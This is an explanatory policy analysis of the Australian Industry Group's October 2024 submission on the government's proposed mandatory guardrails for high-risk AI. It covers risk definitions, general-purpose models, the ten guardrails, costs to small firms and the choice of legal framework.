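# The Australian Industry Group's submission on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI (October 2024)

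## What the government proposed in September 2024

The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group) is a national employer organisation. The "Ai" stands for "Australian Industry", not artificial intelligence. Ai Group took the name in 1998, when the Metal Trades Industry Association of Australia merged with the Australian Chamber of Manufactures. It traces its origins to the Iron Trades Employers' Association, which employers formed in Sydney in December 1873 in response to the country's first trade unions. Industrial relations are still part of its legal identity, and it files its yearly accounts with the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, under the Act that governs registered unions and employer associations, as its *Designated Officer's Certificate* (2025) shows.

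In September 2024 the Australian Government asked for comments on a plan to impose binding duties, which it called "mandatory guardrails", on organisations that develop or use high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). Ai Group (2024) responded on 4 October, the day the consultation closed. The seven-page *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, signed by Louise McGrath, Ai Group's head of industry development and policy, describes the organisation's members as businesses ranging from large international companies to family-run small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), across a wide range of industries. The government received more than 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*.

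### How the proposals came about

The process began in June 2023 with a discussion paper on whether Australia's existing safeguards were fit for purpose. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, announced it in *Safe and responsible AI*. The consultation ran until 4 August 2023, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted over 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals.

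The Australian Government responded in January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It reported broad agreement among respondents that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient where an AI system could cause harm. Respondents also agreed that regulation should be based on risk and should spare low-risk uses from onerous rules. Industry groups wanted the government to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The government itself concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms before they occurred, and it promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. It wanted low-risk uses to continue "largely unimpeded".

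The government set up a temporary expert group to work out the options. The group first met on 2 February 2024, and its term was due to end on 30 June. Husic (2024), in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, named twelve members with backgrounds in computer science, law, ethics, technical standards and Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. He did not introduce any of them as a representative of employers or unions, so the public consultation was the main formal way for a body like Ai Group to contribute.

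The result was the proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). It was released on 5 September 2024, according to the Department of Home Affairs (*Home Affairs submission*), and respondents had four weeks to comment. Also on 5 September, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (Husic, 2024) explained that businesses could start using the standard immediately, while the binding rules were still under discussion.

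### High-risk because of its use

The guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI, which the department proposed to define in two ways. The first is based on what an organisation does with a system, and the second on the model itself, which covers general-purpose AI.

The use-based route is for AI whose uses are known or foreseeable. An organisation would assess its own system against six principles, taken as a whole:

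- (a) the risk of adverse impacts on a person's rights under Australian human rights law, without justification, and under Australia's international human rights obligations;
- (b) the risk of harm to a person's health, whether physical or mental, or to their safety;
- (c) the risk that a person suffers adverse legal effects, defamation or something of similar significance;
- (d) the risk of adverse impacts on groups of people, or on the collective rights of cultural groups;
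- (e) the risk of wider harm to Australia's economy, society or environment, or to the rule of law;
- (f) how severe and how extensive the impacts in (a) to (e) would be.

Australia has no federal charter of rights, so principle (a) refers both to domestic statutes, mostly about discrimination, and to the treaties Australia has joined. Principle (c) matters most where people cannot opt out, for instance when a system affects their access to housing or finance. Principle (d) responds to concern about First Nations people and other groups that past systems have served badly. Principle (e) is the broadest of the six, and the department's examples range from election disinformation and voice-cloning scams to badly designed automated environmental approvals.

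Almost any system carries some risk of an adverse impact on somebody, so principles (a) to (e) alone would cover nearly everything, and principle (f) has to narrow the category. Under (f), an organisation would consider who might be harmed, how many people, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The department suggested that the organisation might also consider how well existing measures reduce the risk. That last factor is a little awkward because reducing risk is one of the duties that would come with the high-risk label, so a careful firm could argue that its precautions exempt it from the rules that require them.

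The worked examples come mostly from the workplace, Ai Group's area of expertise. The department would treat an automated CV scanner that decides whether a candidate suits a job as high-risk, since it can deny people work and discriminate against particular groups. An automated rostering system could be high-risk, for example if it ignored an employee's caring duties. A system that monitors activity at a computer or on a factory floor to make consequential decisions about someone's employment might also be high-risk. Software that pre-fills payroll forms from existing attendance data probably would not be.

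The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes recruitment, credit scoring and the assessment of asylum applications. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had a shorter list. The department leaned towards principles for two reasons. First, a list of whole domains covers harmless uses within them, and the EU had needed an exemption for tasks such as narrow procedural ones. Second, a list becomes outdated, while principles can cover uses that nobody had thought of when the law was drafted.

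Principles give a firm less certainty than a list where it can look up its product, because the firm has to judge whether the product is high-risk, and a regulator may later disagree. The department seems to have been aware of this, since it asked respondents whether the principles were clear enough or whether a list of illustrative uses was needed. It also asked whether some uses were dangerous enough to ban outright, as the EU had done with certain manipulative systems.

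### High-risk because the model is general-purpose

Assessing AI by its use works only if someone can foresee that use. Large language models and image generators can do many things their developers never planned for, and the department worried that by the time a particular danger became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed to treat general-purpose AI (GPAI) models separately. Adapting Canadian wording, it defined a GPAI model as one that can be used, or adapted for use, for a variety of purposes, both directly and as a component of other systems. This definition depends on the model's capabilities, regardless of its developer's intentions.

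The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models. Canada had proposed the same. The EU takes a lighter approach, setting minimum duties for every GPAI model and adding more for models that pose "systemic risk". Since most highly capable models come from overseas, the department thought it important to keep Australia's rules close to those of other countries.

The department first limited this route to advanced, highly capable models, but eleven pages later it proposed to cover all models that meet its definition. The second proposal is much broader because the definition sets no minimum level of capability. Read literally, it includes a small, freely available language model as well as the largest systems from the leading laboratories.

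In two consultation questions, the government asked whether the guardrails should apply to all GPAI models and what would be a suitable sign that a model is high-risk. The options it gave for the second were the six principles, advice from a scientific panel or government, or a technical measure such as a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS.

A computing threshold classifies AI models by the total number of operations used to train them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, would reach the lower total in about twelve days and the higher one in a little under four months. The department's glossary, however, defines FLOPS as operations *per second*, a measure of speed. Under that definition, the threshold would have covered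 no models, because no computer in 2024 came anywhere near 10^25 operations per second. The department presumably meant total operations, but a statute would have to state this explicitly.

Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can work out in advance whether a model will fall above or below it. But it is only a proxy for risk. The department described computing power and underlying capability as potentially significant predictors of risk, not measures of it.

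### The ten guardrails

An organisation whose AI was high-risk by either route would have ten duties. The department divided most of them between developers and deployers. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system, including internally, to provide a product or service. If a manufacturer buys a CV scanner from the software company that built it and uses it to sort job applicants, the software company is the developer and the manufacturer is the deployer. A manufacturer that built and used its own scanner would be both.

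| Guardrail | What developers would do | What deployers would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have and publish an accountability process | Set out policies, roles, staff training and a plan for complying with the law | Set out who oversees the system once it is in use |
| 2. Manage risks | Identify and reduce risks, including those built into a GPAI model | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of their own use |
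| 3. Protect systems and govern data | Check, trace and secure training and test data | Do the same for any data they add |
| 4. Test and monitor | Test against measures that suit the system's purpose, and keep refining it after release | Watch the system in operation for new risks |
| 5. Allow human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand it and step in | Give the people in charge of it the skills to do so |
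| 6. Inform end-users | Build in ways to label AI-generated content | Tell people when AI helps decide something about them or is talking to them, and label content as best they can |
| 7. Let people challenge outcomes | (no separate duty) | Set up a channel for complaints |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | Explain the system's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
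| 9. Keep records | Document data, design, training and testing | Document deployment and use |
| 10. Assess conformity | Show compliance before deployment | Possibly obtain a new assessment after retraining or other significant changes |

Conformity assessment is a formal check that an organisation has met the other guardrails, and it ends in a certificate. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator would do the checking. The choice greatly affects the cost and how far people can trust the certificate.

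Developers of general-purpose AI would also have to run adversarial tests, in which they try to bring out dangerous capabilities. Any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the Australian Government.

The duties are split so that each falls on whoever has the information and control to carry it out. A business that reaches a model through an online interface cannot inspect the training data or change how the model works, so the developer is responsible for those. But the developer may know little about the workplace or clinic where the system is used. Guardrail 8 addresses this by having the developer and the business share information with each other for as long as the system is in use.

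The line between developer and deployer is unclear when a deployer modifies a system it has bought. The definition of a developer includes the verb "adapts", so a company that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own records could take on the developer's heavier obligations. Under the EU Act, a business counts as the developer if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. The department asked respondents how much a deployer in Australia should be able to adapt a system before becoming its developer. It raised open-source models as a further difficulty, because anyone can alter a model once its developer has released it publicly.

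### Why act before harm occurs

All ten duties are preventive (*ex ante*), so an organisation would have to meet them whether or not anyone had been hurt. Much of the existing law is enforced after harm occurs, when a person who has suffered discrimination or injury complains or sues. The department argued that this approach suits AI poorly for several reasons. A faulty system can harm many people quickly, across several sectors, before the first case reaches a court. Victims may not know that AI was involved, and if they do, it is hard to prove what went wrong because the system is opaque. Existing laws also tend to bind the business that uses AI but not the developer, even though some faults begin in development. Some possible harms, such as those from the use of AI in weapons, are too serious to leave to compensation afterwards.

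Under Australian law, makers of medicines and medical devices already have to meet safety requirements before they sell, and the department cited that regime as a precedent for preventive rules on AI. It also pointed to past harms, including a recruiting tool at Amazon that favoured men and a wrongful arrest in the United States after a false facial-recognition match. Those cases are good evidence that AI can cause the kinds of harm the principles describe, but weaker evidence that the ten duties, as proposed, would have prevented it.

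A preventive duty also imposes compliance costs whenever it applies, even for systems that would never have caused harm, so the breadth of the high-risk definition matters a great deal to business. The department gave no estimate of these costs in the paper. It acknowledged that record-keeping could be a major burden, especially for SMEs, suggested that they might keep less detailed documents, and asked for other ideas. Organisations subject to the guardrails would still have to comply with existing law, including the Privacy Act and the Fair Work Act.

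The department offered three options for putting the guardrails into law. Option 1, the domain-specific approach, would add them to existing laws sector by sector. Option 2 would create a framework law that takes effect as Parliament amends other laws to refer to it. Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach, would create a standalone AI Act with an independent regulator.

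## Ai Group on high-risk AI, general-purpose models and the guardrails

Ai Group supported defining high-risk AI by principles, but it asked for more guidance on applying them, with clear examples and case studies. The department had supplied a few examples, such as a CV scanner and payroll software, but it chose them as borderline cases to draw comment. A firm whose product resembles none of them would have little guidance.

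Other respondents also found the principles hard to apply. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, pointed out in *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) that the department had not said how many principles a system must meet to be high-risk. If one is enough, the principles on human rights and on wider harm to society could cover many harmless systems. The association wanted to combine principles with a short list of prohibited or restricted uses. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, preferred principles to a list because an incomplete or outdated list gives businesses false certainty. It accepted that examples of high-risk and low-risk uses could help as guidance if regulators were equipped to keep them current.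 Ai Group's request is close to the Commission's position, and the government could grant it without changing the proposal.

### Risk as a scale

Ai Group more sharply criticised the department for treating risk as "a binary proposition with all consequences equally catastrophic". It argued that this approach is inconsistent with existing ways of managing risk and does not help businesses or consumers make informed decisions. It pointed to Australia's fire danger ratings as a better model.

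All of Australia has used the current fire danger ratings since 1 September 2022, according to the National Emergency Management Agency's *Knowing The Australian Fire Danger Ratings Could Save Your Life*. The four levels are Moderate, High, Extreme and Catastrophic. Each comes with an instruction, from "plan and prepare" for Moderate to leaving bushfire risk areas for Catastrophic. Days that call for no special action get no rating. The scale was still in use on 12 October 2026, when the authorities declared an extreme fire risk across Sydney, as Xinhua reported in *Extreme fire danger rating declared for Sydney* (2026).

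Ai Group's criticism is overstated when applied to how the Department of Industry, Science and Resources would assess risk. The sixth principle already makes severity, extent and likelihood part of the assessment, and low-risk systems would fall outside the rules. Even for high-risk systems, the department wanted precautions proportionate to the severity and likelihood of the harm, and guardrails tailored to a system's risk profile.

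The criticism is fairer when applied to legal consequences. However finely an organisation weighs the risk, either all ten guardrails apply or none do. The EU and Canada had included an intermediate level, with rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI and on labelling AI-generated content that also cover systems that are not high-risk. The department noted this but proposed the equivalent Australian duty only for high-risk AI.

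Fire ratings are an awkward precedent for a graded law, however, because they inform the public about danger, while the legal rule that goes with them is binary. On dangerous days the fire authorities can declare a total fire ban. In Victoria, anyone who breaches one faces large fines or even prison, according to the Country Fire Authority's *About Total Fire Bans*. The authority's chief officer considers the rating along with other factors, such as fires already burning and the crews available, and can declare a ban on a day rated below Extreme. The department could have done the same for AI, with published risk levels for buyers and consumers and a single threshold for the guardrails.

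Unlike a fire rating, a measure of AI risk would need to cover the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. South Australia's Country Fire Service explains in *Australian Fire Danger Ratings* that a rating shows how dangerous a bushfire would be if one started, not how likely one is. The Bureau of Meteorology forecasts the fire rating, whereas an AI developer or deployer would assess its own system and would have a financial reason to choose a low level. Fire danger also depends on weather and vegetation, which scientists can combine into an index. Firms have no comparable formula for weighing discrimination against ten job applicants and a small risk of physical injury to one.

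Grading a risk does not guarantee that people understand it. Australia replaced its earlier fire ratings after research found that most people in bushfire areas did not understand them. The new ratings are simpler, and they are useful because each level is tied to an action. Ai Group did not propose any levels for AI or say which duties should come with each.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney set out a more developed alternative in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024). Its co-director, Edward Santow, was a member of the government's expert group on AI. The institute proposed a risk matrix covering the context of use, several kinds of harm and the likely public benefits, which would take account of the severity, extent and likelihood of each effect. Firms could also ask a regulator or other independent authority to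 review their assessments. The matrix would still produce a yes-or-no answer, but one that was easier to predict and check. This would deal with much of the uncertainty that worried Ai Group without requiring separate duties for every level of risk.

### An automated roster, judged both ways

The department's example of an automated rostering system shows what a graded law would change. The details and numbers here are invented for illustration, and neither the department nor Ai Group worked through the example this way.

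Suppose an employer has 400 staff, of whom 60 care for children or elderly relatives. It could use rostering software in three ways:

| Roster | How it works | Carers given a shift they cannot work, per month | Yes/no test | Graded scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | A supervisor corrects the software's draft before staff see it | 1 | Probably not high-risk: no guardrails | Moderate: tell staff about the software and keep the supervisor's check |
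| Swappable | The software publishes the roster, and staff can decline shifts without penalty | 10 | Arguable: all ten guardrails or none | High: also test for clashes with caring duties and set up a complaints channel |
| Binding | The software publishes the roster and offers fewer hours to anyone who declines a shift | 30 | High-risk: all ten guardrails | Extreme: all ten guardrails |

Both methods treat the binding roster the same way, but they differ on intermediate cases. Under the yes/no test, the employer with the swappable roster has either the same duties as one that penalises its carers or no new duties. A graded law would give it some duties, which seems to match the actual risk more closely.

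The graded law has drawbacks too. Firms and regulators would have two boundaries to argue over above the lowest level of the scale in this example, compared with one under the yes/no test. A mistake at either matters less, because a firm that misjudges its level gets a few duties wrong instead of all ten. But every employer with rostering software would have to work out its level, including the many that could quickly rule themselves out under a yes/no test.

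The Productivity Commission considered it crucial that regulators compare an AI system with what would realistically happen without it, and neither method does this. If the employer's managers used to write the roster by hand and each month gave 15 carers shifts they could not work, the swappable roster would be an improvement, but the binding roster would still be worse. Heavy duties might discourage the employer from adopting the swappable roster.

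The result depends heavily on the threshold the government sets for high risk. The Australian Information Industry Association wanted a system to count as high-risk only where there is "a clear and imminent threat of harm". Even the binding roster might not meet that test, since losing shifts over several months is serious for a worker but hard to describe as imminent. Ai Group did not propose a specific threshold.

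### General-purpose models

Ai Group called the inclusion of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in the high-risk category "understandable given their potential for unforeseen risks". It asked the department to say more about the indicators that would make such a model high-risk, and suggested technical capabilities and potential impacts. It also warned that a model with applications across several industries might count as general-purpose even though its usefulness is very limited.

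Ai Group gave no example with this brief warning, but one might be a small model that reads dates and amounts from invoices. A builder, a hospital and a shop could all use it, though it does only one job. The department's definition of narrow AI partly addresses the concern, since it covers systems that address a specific problem and need redesigning before they can do anything else. The invoice reader would probably count as narrow. A small language model that writes passable emails and summaries is a harder case, because it serves a variety of purposes and so meets the GPAI definition.

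Capability and impact are sensible indicators for separating that small model from a leading one, but Ai Group proposed no threshold for either, did not say how to measure them and did not choose among the indicators the department had suggested. It also did not say directly whether the guardrails should apply to all GPAI models.

The Australian Information Industry Association did answer that question, opposing the treatment of all GPAI as high-risk by default. It gave customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications as examples of potentially low-risk uses. It thought its mix of principles and listed uses would catch the dangerous cases. It also criticised the EU for confusing computing power with risk in its computing threshold, and said technical progress could soon make the figure obsolete.

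The chatbot is a weak example because it is one use of a model, and the department was concerned about the model itself. The same model could answer questions about parcel deliveries for one customer and help another write scam messages, so one harmless use does not settle whether the developer should have to test the model for dangerous abilities. The small language model is a better example, since a model with little ability gives its users less to misuse. The two industry bodies also come closest to agreeing on this point, as both doubted that being general-purpose is enough to make a model dangerous.

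Their answers would lead to different laws, though. If the government followed the association, a developer would have no duties under the guardrails until someone used its model for a high-risk purpose. Ai Group's approach would allow duties on the developer of a highly capable model from the start, if the indicators were clear. The Productivity Commission was even more cautious than the association about regulating early. It expected rules based on hypothetical harms to be either ineffective or too restrictive, and preferred to deal with real risks as they emerged. Ai Group's use of the word "understandable" puts it closer to the department, which feared acting too late, than to the association or the commission.

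### The replies on the guardrails

Ai Group rejected none of the ten guardrails. It went through most of them in turn, usually agreeing with the aim and then asking for help or a lighter version:

| Guardrail | Ai Group's view | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Agreed | Requirements that scale with the size of the firm, and simpler reporting for small ones |
| 2. Risk management | Called it critical | Government templates or frameworks |
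| 3. Data governance | Supported it | Practical guidelines on bias in training data, consistent with other data rules |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Called both vital, but objected to the continuing duty to monitor | A central repository for test results and significant incidents |
| 5. Human oversight | Made no separate comment | Nothing specific |
| 6. Informing end-users | Supported it | Simple standard labels, rules specific to each field, and leeway in emergencies |
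| 7. Challenging outcomes | Supported it where no human oversees the decision | Clear complaint channels, with simpler procedures for SMEs |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Made no separate comment, but raised confidentiality concerns | Standard confidentiality agreements |
| 9. Record-keeping | Called it necessary | Guidance on what to keep and for how long, in line with existing law |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Called it valuable | A government certification program with tiers based on a firm's size and resources |

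Ai Group's reply on challenging outcomes is narrower than the department's proposal. The department wanted anyone adversely affected by a high-risk system to be able to complain, whether or not a person was involved in the decision. Ai Group described the complaints process as important "in circumstances where there is no human oversight". If the law followed that wording, an employer could avoid the duty to provide a complaints process by having a supervisor approve whatever the software produced.

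Whether that would matter depends on what counts as oversight, and Ai Group did not comment on the guardrail that covers it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted the person overseeing a system to be qualified to interpret its output and understand its limits. It recognised that constant human involvement is sometimes impractical and can make a system less reliable. In those cases, it wanted a person to be able to review the result later and reverse it. A supervisor who approves every roster without reading it would not meet this standard. The submission does not show whether Ai Group accepted the standard or simply did not consider it.

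### What it would cost small firms

The submission focuses mainly on the cost to SMEs. Ai Group expected small firms to pay for compliance staff or consultants with money they would otherwise spend on research or expansion. It feared that this would make them less able to compete with larger firms, that some new firms would never enter the market, and that changes to working practices would disrupt daily operations. It added that AI is only one of many risks employers have to manage.

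The basic reasoning is sound, because part of the cost of compliance does not depend on a firm's size. If documenting and certifying a system cost $50,000 (an invented figure), that would be 5% of annual sales for a firm selling $1 million a year and 0.05% for one selling $100 million. But many small employers that use AI only for low-risk tasks would have no new duties. Ai Group gave no figures of its own for the cost of any guardrail and did not estimate how many members use AI that might count as high-risk, so it is impossible to tell whether the burden would be serious for thousands of firms or for a few dozen.

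To reduce the burden, Ai Group asked for grants or subsidies for training, technology and advice. It also wanted templates and checklists, a phased start that gave SMEs more time, and a task force to hear from them. Such help had wide support. The Australian Information Industry Association suggested tax relief and regulatory sandboxes, in which small firms could test AI systems in real conditions before meeting every rule. The Human Technology Institute, whose main concern was human rights, also recommended targeted support for SMEs and thought a regulator or a peak body (Ai Group calls itself one) could provide it.

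Giving small firms lighter duties is harder to justify than helping them meet the duties. Ai Group asked for a risk-based approach, yet its proposed certification tiers depend on a company's size and resources, which are a poor guide to risk. A five-person software company could sell a CV scanner to hundreds of employers and affect more people than a large manufacturer that uses AI only to schedule maintenance. The department had suggested that accountability processes should reflect both the size of the business and the specific risks. If certifiers also checked small developers' products less thoroughly, careful buyers would trust those developers' certificates less.

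Alongside the costs, Ai Group listed four possible benefits of the guardrails for SMEs: greater trust among customers and investors, better risk management, easier access to overseas markets and a competitive advantage for firms that adopt the rules early. The last is doubtful. Any advantage would be temporary, because competitors selling the same kind of high-risk system must also comply once the guardrails are compulsory. Ai Group did not try to weigh these benefits against the costs.

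### Monitoring and trade secrets

Ai Group's most specific commercial objection was to the continuing duty to monitor a system after its sale. It argued that this duty ties buyer and seller together for longer than would usually be warranted, and that it could keep small firms from becoming AI developers.

A small developer might sell a quality-control system to 40 factories for a one-off price. In an ordinary sale, most of its obligations would end with the warranty. Under the proposal, it would have to keep handling reports from all 40, perhaps long after it had moved on to another product. Each factory would also depend on a supplier it might prefer to leave.

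The objection is much weaker when the developer and customer already have an ongoing relationship. A business that uses a model through an online interface is paying for a service, and only the developer can fix the model. Safety is also a good reason for monitoring, because testing before the sale is not enough when a system's performance can change as conditions move away from those in its training data.

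A time limit on a developer's duty to monitor would resolve part of the conflict. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not say when the duty would end, and Ai Group did not suggest a date or event. The Human Technology Institute came closer to a solution by proposing an extra guardrail that would require a plan for safely decommissioning each high-risk system. The plan could set out when support stops and what the customer must do then.

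Ai Group also feared that sharing test data and performance figures would expose trade secrets to competitors, or customers' personal information to unauthorised people. It wanted firms to anonymise the data they share, and it wanted standard agreements limiting the use of that data to regulatory compliance. These concerns are in some tension with its request for a central repository where companies would report and share test results and significant incidents. The repository was meant to reduce the burden on individual firms, presumably by sparing them from repeating one another's tests.

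The two requests can be reconciled only by deciding who may access the repository, and Ai Group did not say who should. If only a regulator had access, trade secrets would be fairly safe, but other firms could not reuse the results and would save little. Opening the repository to every company would bring the savings but also show competitors where a product performs badly. Removing names from the data would protect workers but not suppliers, because a supplier's secret may be its product's error rate, and buyers need to know which product that rate belongs to.

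The department had already addressed confidentiality in one sentence, which required developers to take into account "the need to protect commercially sensitive information or trade secrets" when giving information to deployers. That information would include the system's data sources and main design decisions. Each organisation would keep full test methods and results in its own records, which relevant authorities could request. The proposal would not have required a company to give its complete test data to competitors, so Ai Group's fear goes further than the text supports. But the department did not explain how a developer should decide what to withhold, or who would settle a dispute. Standard confidentiality agreements would be a reasonable way to fill that gap.

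The Australian Information Industry Association was more worried about training data. It objected that disclosing data sources and collection methods would reveal valuable secrets without showing a deployer whether a model suits its purpose, and it recommended testing the model's outputs instead. But Ai Group was reluctant to see firms share the results of such tests. If a developer could withhold both the data details and the test results, a manufacturer choosing a CV scanner would have little to rely on except the seller's assurances. Ai Group represents businesses across the economy, many of which will buy far more AI than they build, so strict secrecy could work against its own members.

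## Which law Ai Group wanted, and why not a standalone AI Act

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three legal options. The choice among them would determine when a firm's duties began, who enforced them, and whether they applied to the company that built an AI system as well as the company using it.

### How each option would bind a firm

Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, government agencies would review the laws they administer for gaps and add the missing guardrails. The guardrails would become part of laws that firms already had to obey, and existing regulators would enforce them with their existing powers. The United Kingdom had taken a similar approach under Rishi Sunak, giving its regulators five general principles to apply in their own fields. The department thought Option 1 would cause little disruption, spare single-sector businesses from duplicate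 rules and let the government learn as it went.

It also expected different agencies to adopt the guardrails in different ways, and some regulators to delay the work because they lacked money or technical skill. Preventive duties could be added only to regimes that already allow for them, such as therapeutic goods regulation. To introduce such duties across the economy, the government might need parts of Option 2 or 3 as well.

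Option 2, the framework approach, would put the definition of high-risk AI and the guardrails into a single law, but a guardrail would be enforceable only once another law referred to it. Australia already has a law of this kind, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring and investigation powers for use under other Acts. The department expected agencies to adopt the guardrails unchanged in their own laws unless they had compelling policy reasons to alter them. Each law's existing regulator would enforce the guardrails using that law's penalties, so firms in different sectors could face different penalties for breaking the same guardrail.

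The advantage is a shared set of definitions that the government can update in one place, which leaves firms fewer loopholes between laws. But the guardrails would still apply only under laws that referred to them, and several agencies would have to change their laws at about the same time.

Option 3, the whole-of-economy approach, would create an AI Act that imposes the duties directly. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce it. The department would consider letting a sector's own law take precedence where it met or exceeded the Act's standard. This option would make enforcement as well as definitions consistent, and it would cover developers. Its main risks would be duplicate duties and confusion between regulators if Parliament drafted the exceptions badly. The government would also need time and money to set up the regulator.

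The table shows how the options differ for the manufacturer that buys a CV scanner from a software company. It assumes that Parliament would apply the guardrails through workplace law under Options 1 and 2.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Parliament does | Adds guardrails to workplace law | Passes a framework law, then amends workplace law to refer to it | Passes an AI Act |
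| When the manufacturer's duties begin | When the amendment takes effect | When the amendment takes effect; the framework law alone changes nothing | When the Act takes effect |
| Whether the software company has duties | Only if workplace law covers it | Only if workplace law covers it | Yes, as the developer |
| Who enforces them | The workplace regulator | The workplace regulator | The AI regulator, unless workplace law already meets the standard |

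### A blend of Options 1 and 2

In a two-sentence answer to the question about legal options, Ai Group recommended a blend of Options 1 and 2. It said a framework would bring "some consistency and efficiency" to amending existing laws, but that certain domains, particularly workplace relations, need a specific approach "to avoid unintended consequences".

It did not describe those consequences, name any other domain or explain how the two options would fit together. Workplace law could refer to the framework but adjust the guardrails, for example by sending complaints about an automated roster through an existing disputes procedure. Option 2 already allows this where an agency has a good enough reason, so the blend would add very little to it. Alternatively, workplace law could stay outside the framework, with its own rules and perhaps its own definition of high-risk AI. An employer might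 then follow one set of rules for its hiring software and another for the software that assesses its customers for credit.

The effect of a separate regime for workplace relations would depend on which laws it covered. Ai Group's list of laws governing the field includes discrimination, safety, surveillance, corporations, modern slavery and intellectual property law. Excluding all of these from the framework would leave large gaps in it. If Parliament excluded only the Fair Work Act and the instruments made under it, discrimination law could still apply the common guardrails to a CV scanner.

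### Why workplace relations might need its own rules

Ai Group called workplace regulation "already exceptionally prescriptive and complicated". Employers must follow federal, state and territory statutes, awards (which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation), enterprise agreements, contracts and principles developed by the courts. Ai Group argued that the rights and obligations these create depend on one another and typically reflect a careful balance between the interests of industry and workers. On that view, a new duty in one part of the system could upset the balance in another.

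Ai Group gave no example, but dismissals are a plausible one. Suppose a warehouse uses software to measure how fast people work and dismisses a slow worker. Under unfair dismissal law, a tribunal can already examine both the reason for the dismissal and the process. Guardrail 7 would add an internal channel for complaints about the software, and the law would have to settle what happens if the employer's review finds the software at fault after a tribunal has upheld the dismissal. The department accepted that the guardrail would have to work alongside existing complaint routes, and mentioned consumer and administrative law but not dismissal law. State laws complicate this further, because the federal Parliament cannot amend a state's surveillance Act to refer to a federal framework.

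These are good reasons to draft workplace rules carefully, but they do not show that existing law is enough. A worker can claim unfair dismissal only after losing a job, so an applicant rejected by a CV scanner cannot claim it at all.

Four months earlier, Ai Group had taken a firmer position in a submission to a parliamentary committee. Ai Group's *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024) concluded that the workplace relations system was fit for purpose and needed no guardrails except to promote flexibility. It compared AI to personal computers, the internet and email, which it said had not required changes to the workplace legal framework. It acknowledged that some states had introduced or adapted surveillance laws after email and online technology arrived, and that federal law had recently given workers a right to disconnect, but described these changes as relatively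 limited.

The June submission also seems inconsistent. Ai Group said the system required no change, but it called workplace laws "a minefield of technicalities and ambiguities" and asked the government to simplify them. It wanted legal protection for employers who rely in good faith on software to comply with those laws. Ai Group most likely considered the protections for workers sufficient and the rules on pay and job classifications too rigid. If so, its "specific approach" could mean lighter rules for employers, or no AI guardrails at work. The October wording is milder, since Option 1 by definition adds guardrails to existing laws, but Ai Group did not say whether it had changed its position.

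Others who addressed the same committee were less confident about existing law and practice. Macdonald and Heap argued in *Submission to the House of Representatives Standing Committee* that employers can use the same kind of technology either to free up time for more creative work or to intensify work and displace workers. The committee's 2025 report, *The future of work*, found gaps in Australia's regulatory frameworks. It recommended classifying every use of AI in human resources as high-risk, according to the Australian Computer Society's article *Employers push back against AI workplace rules*.

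Ai Group also cited its own March 2024 survey, in which 15% of businesses expected AI to bring a net increase in headcount, 62% expected no net effect and 23% expected a decrease. It fairly presented this outlook as mostly neutral, but among the businesses that expected a change, about three expected a decrease for every two that expected an increase. The percentages are of businesses, not jobs, so a large employer cutting hundreds of positions counts the same as a workshop adding one. At the time, 41% of respondents were not yet engaging with AI, so many of the answers were guesses about technology the business had not adopted.

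The survey has little bearing on the choice of law, because a firm can keep its headcount steady and still use a CV scanner that discriminates. The answers about what was holding businesses back from AI are more relevant. Regulation was not among the main barriers Ai Group reported, which were a poor understanding of the opportunities (63%), skills gaps (53%) and a lack of skills among leaders (41%).

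### Whether Ai Group opposed a European-style Act

Ai Group's October 2024 submission mentioned neither Option 3 (a standalone AI Act) nor the European Union. The department had asked which option would work best, and Ai Group recommended blending the other two, which implies that it ranked a standalone Act lower. The submission does not show whether Ai Group would have opposed such an Act or accepted it as second best.

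The department modelled Option 3 more closely on Canada's bill than on the EU's AI Act. Canada's bill left out AI in medical devices and other systems already under similar oversight, so a business group could reasonably oppose the EU Act and still accept a law with exceptions like Canada's.

Ai Group's earlier statements show a general preference for light regulation. *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2020), written before the European Commission proposed its AI Act, favoured technical standards and regulatory sandboxes, and criticised heavy-handed rules that try to eliminate risks instead of managing them. It cautioned against giving new bodies powers that existing ones already had. But it was open to a new body that filled a real gap, if the government first examined the long-term costs and benefits, the effect on investment and whether the response was proportionate. In its *Automated Decision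 Making and AI Regulation Issues Paper* (2022), Ai Group offered preliminary comments on regulation and again looked forward to an assessment of costs and benefits.

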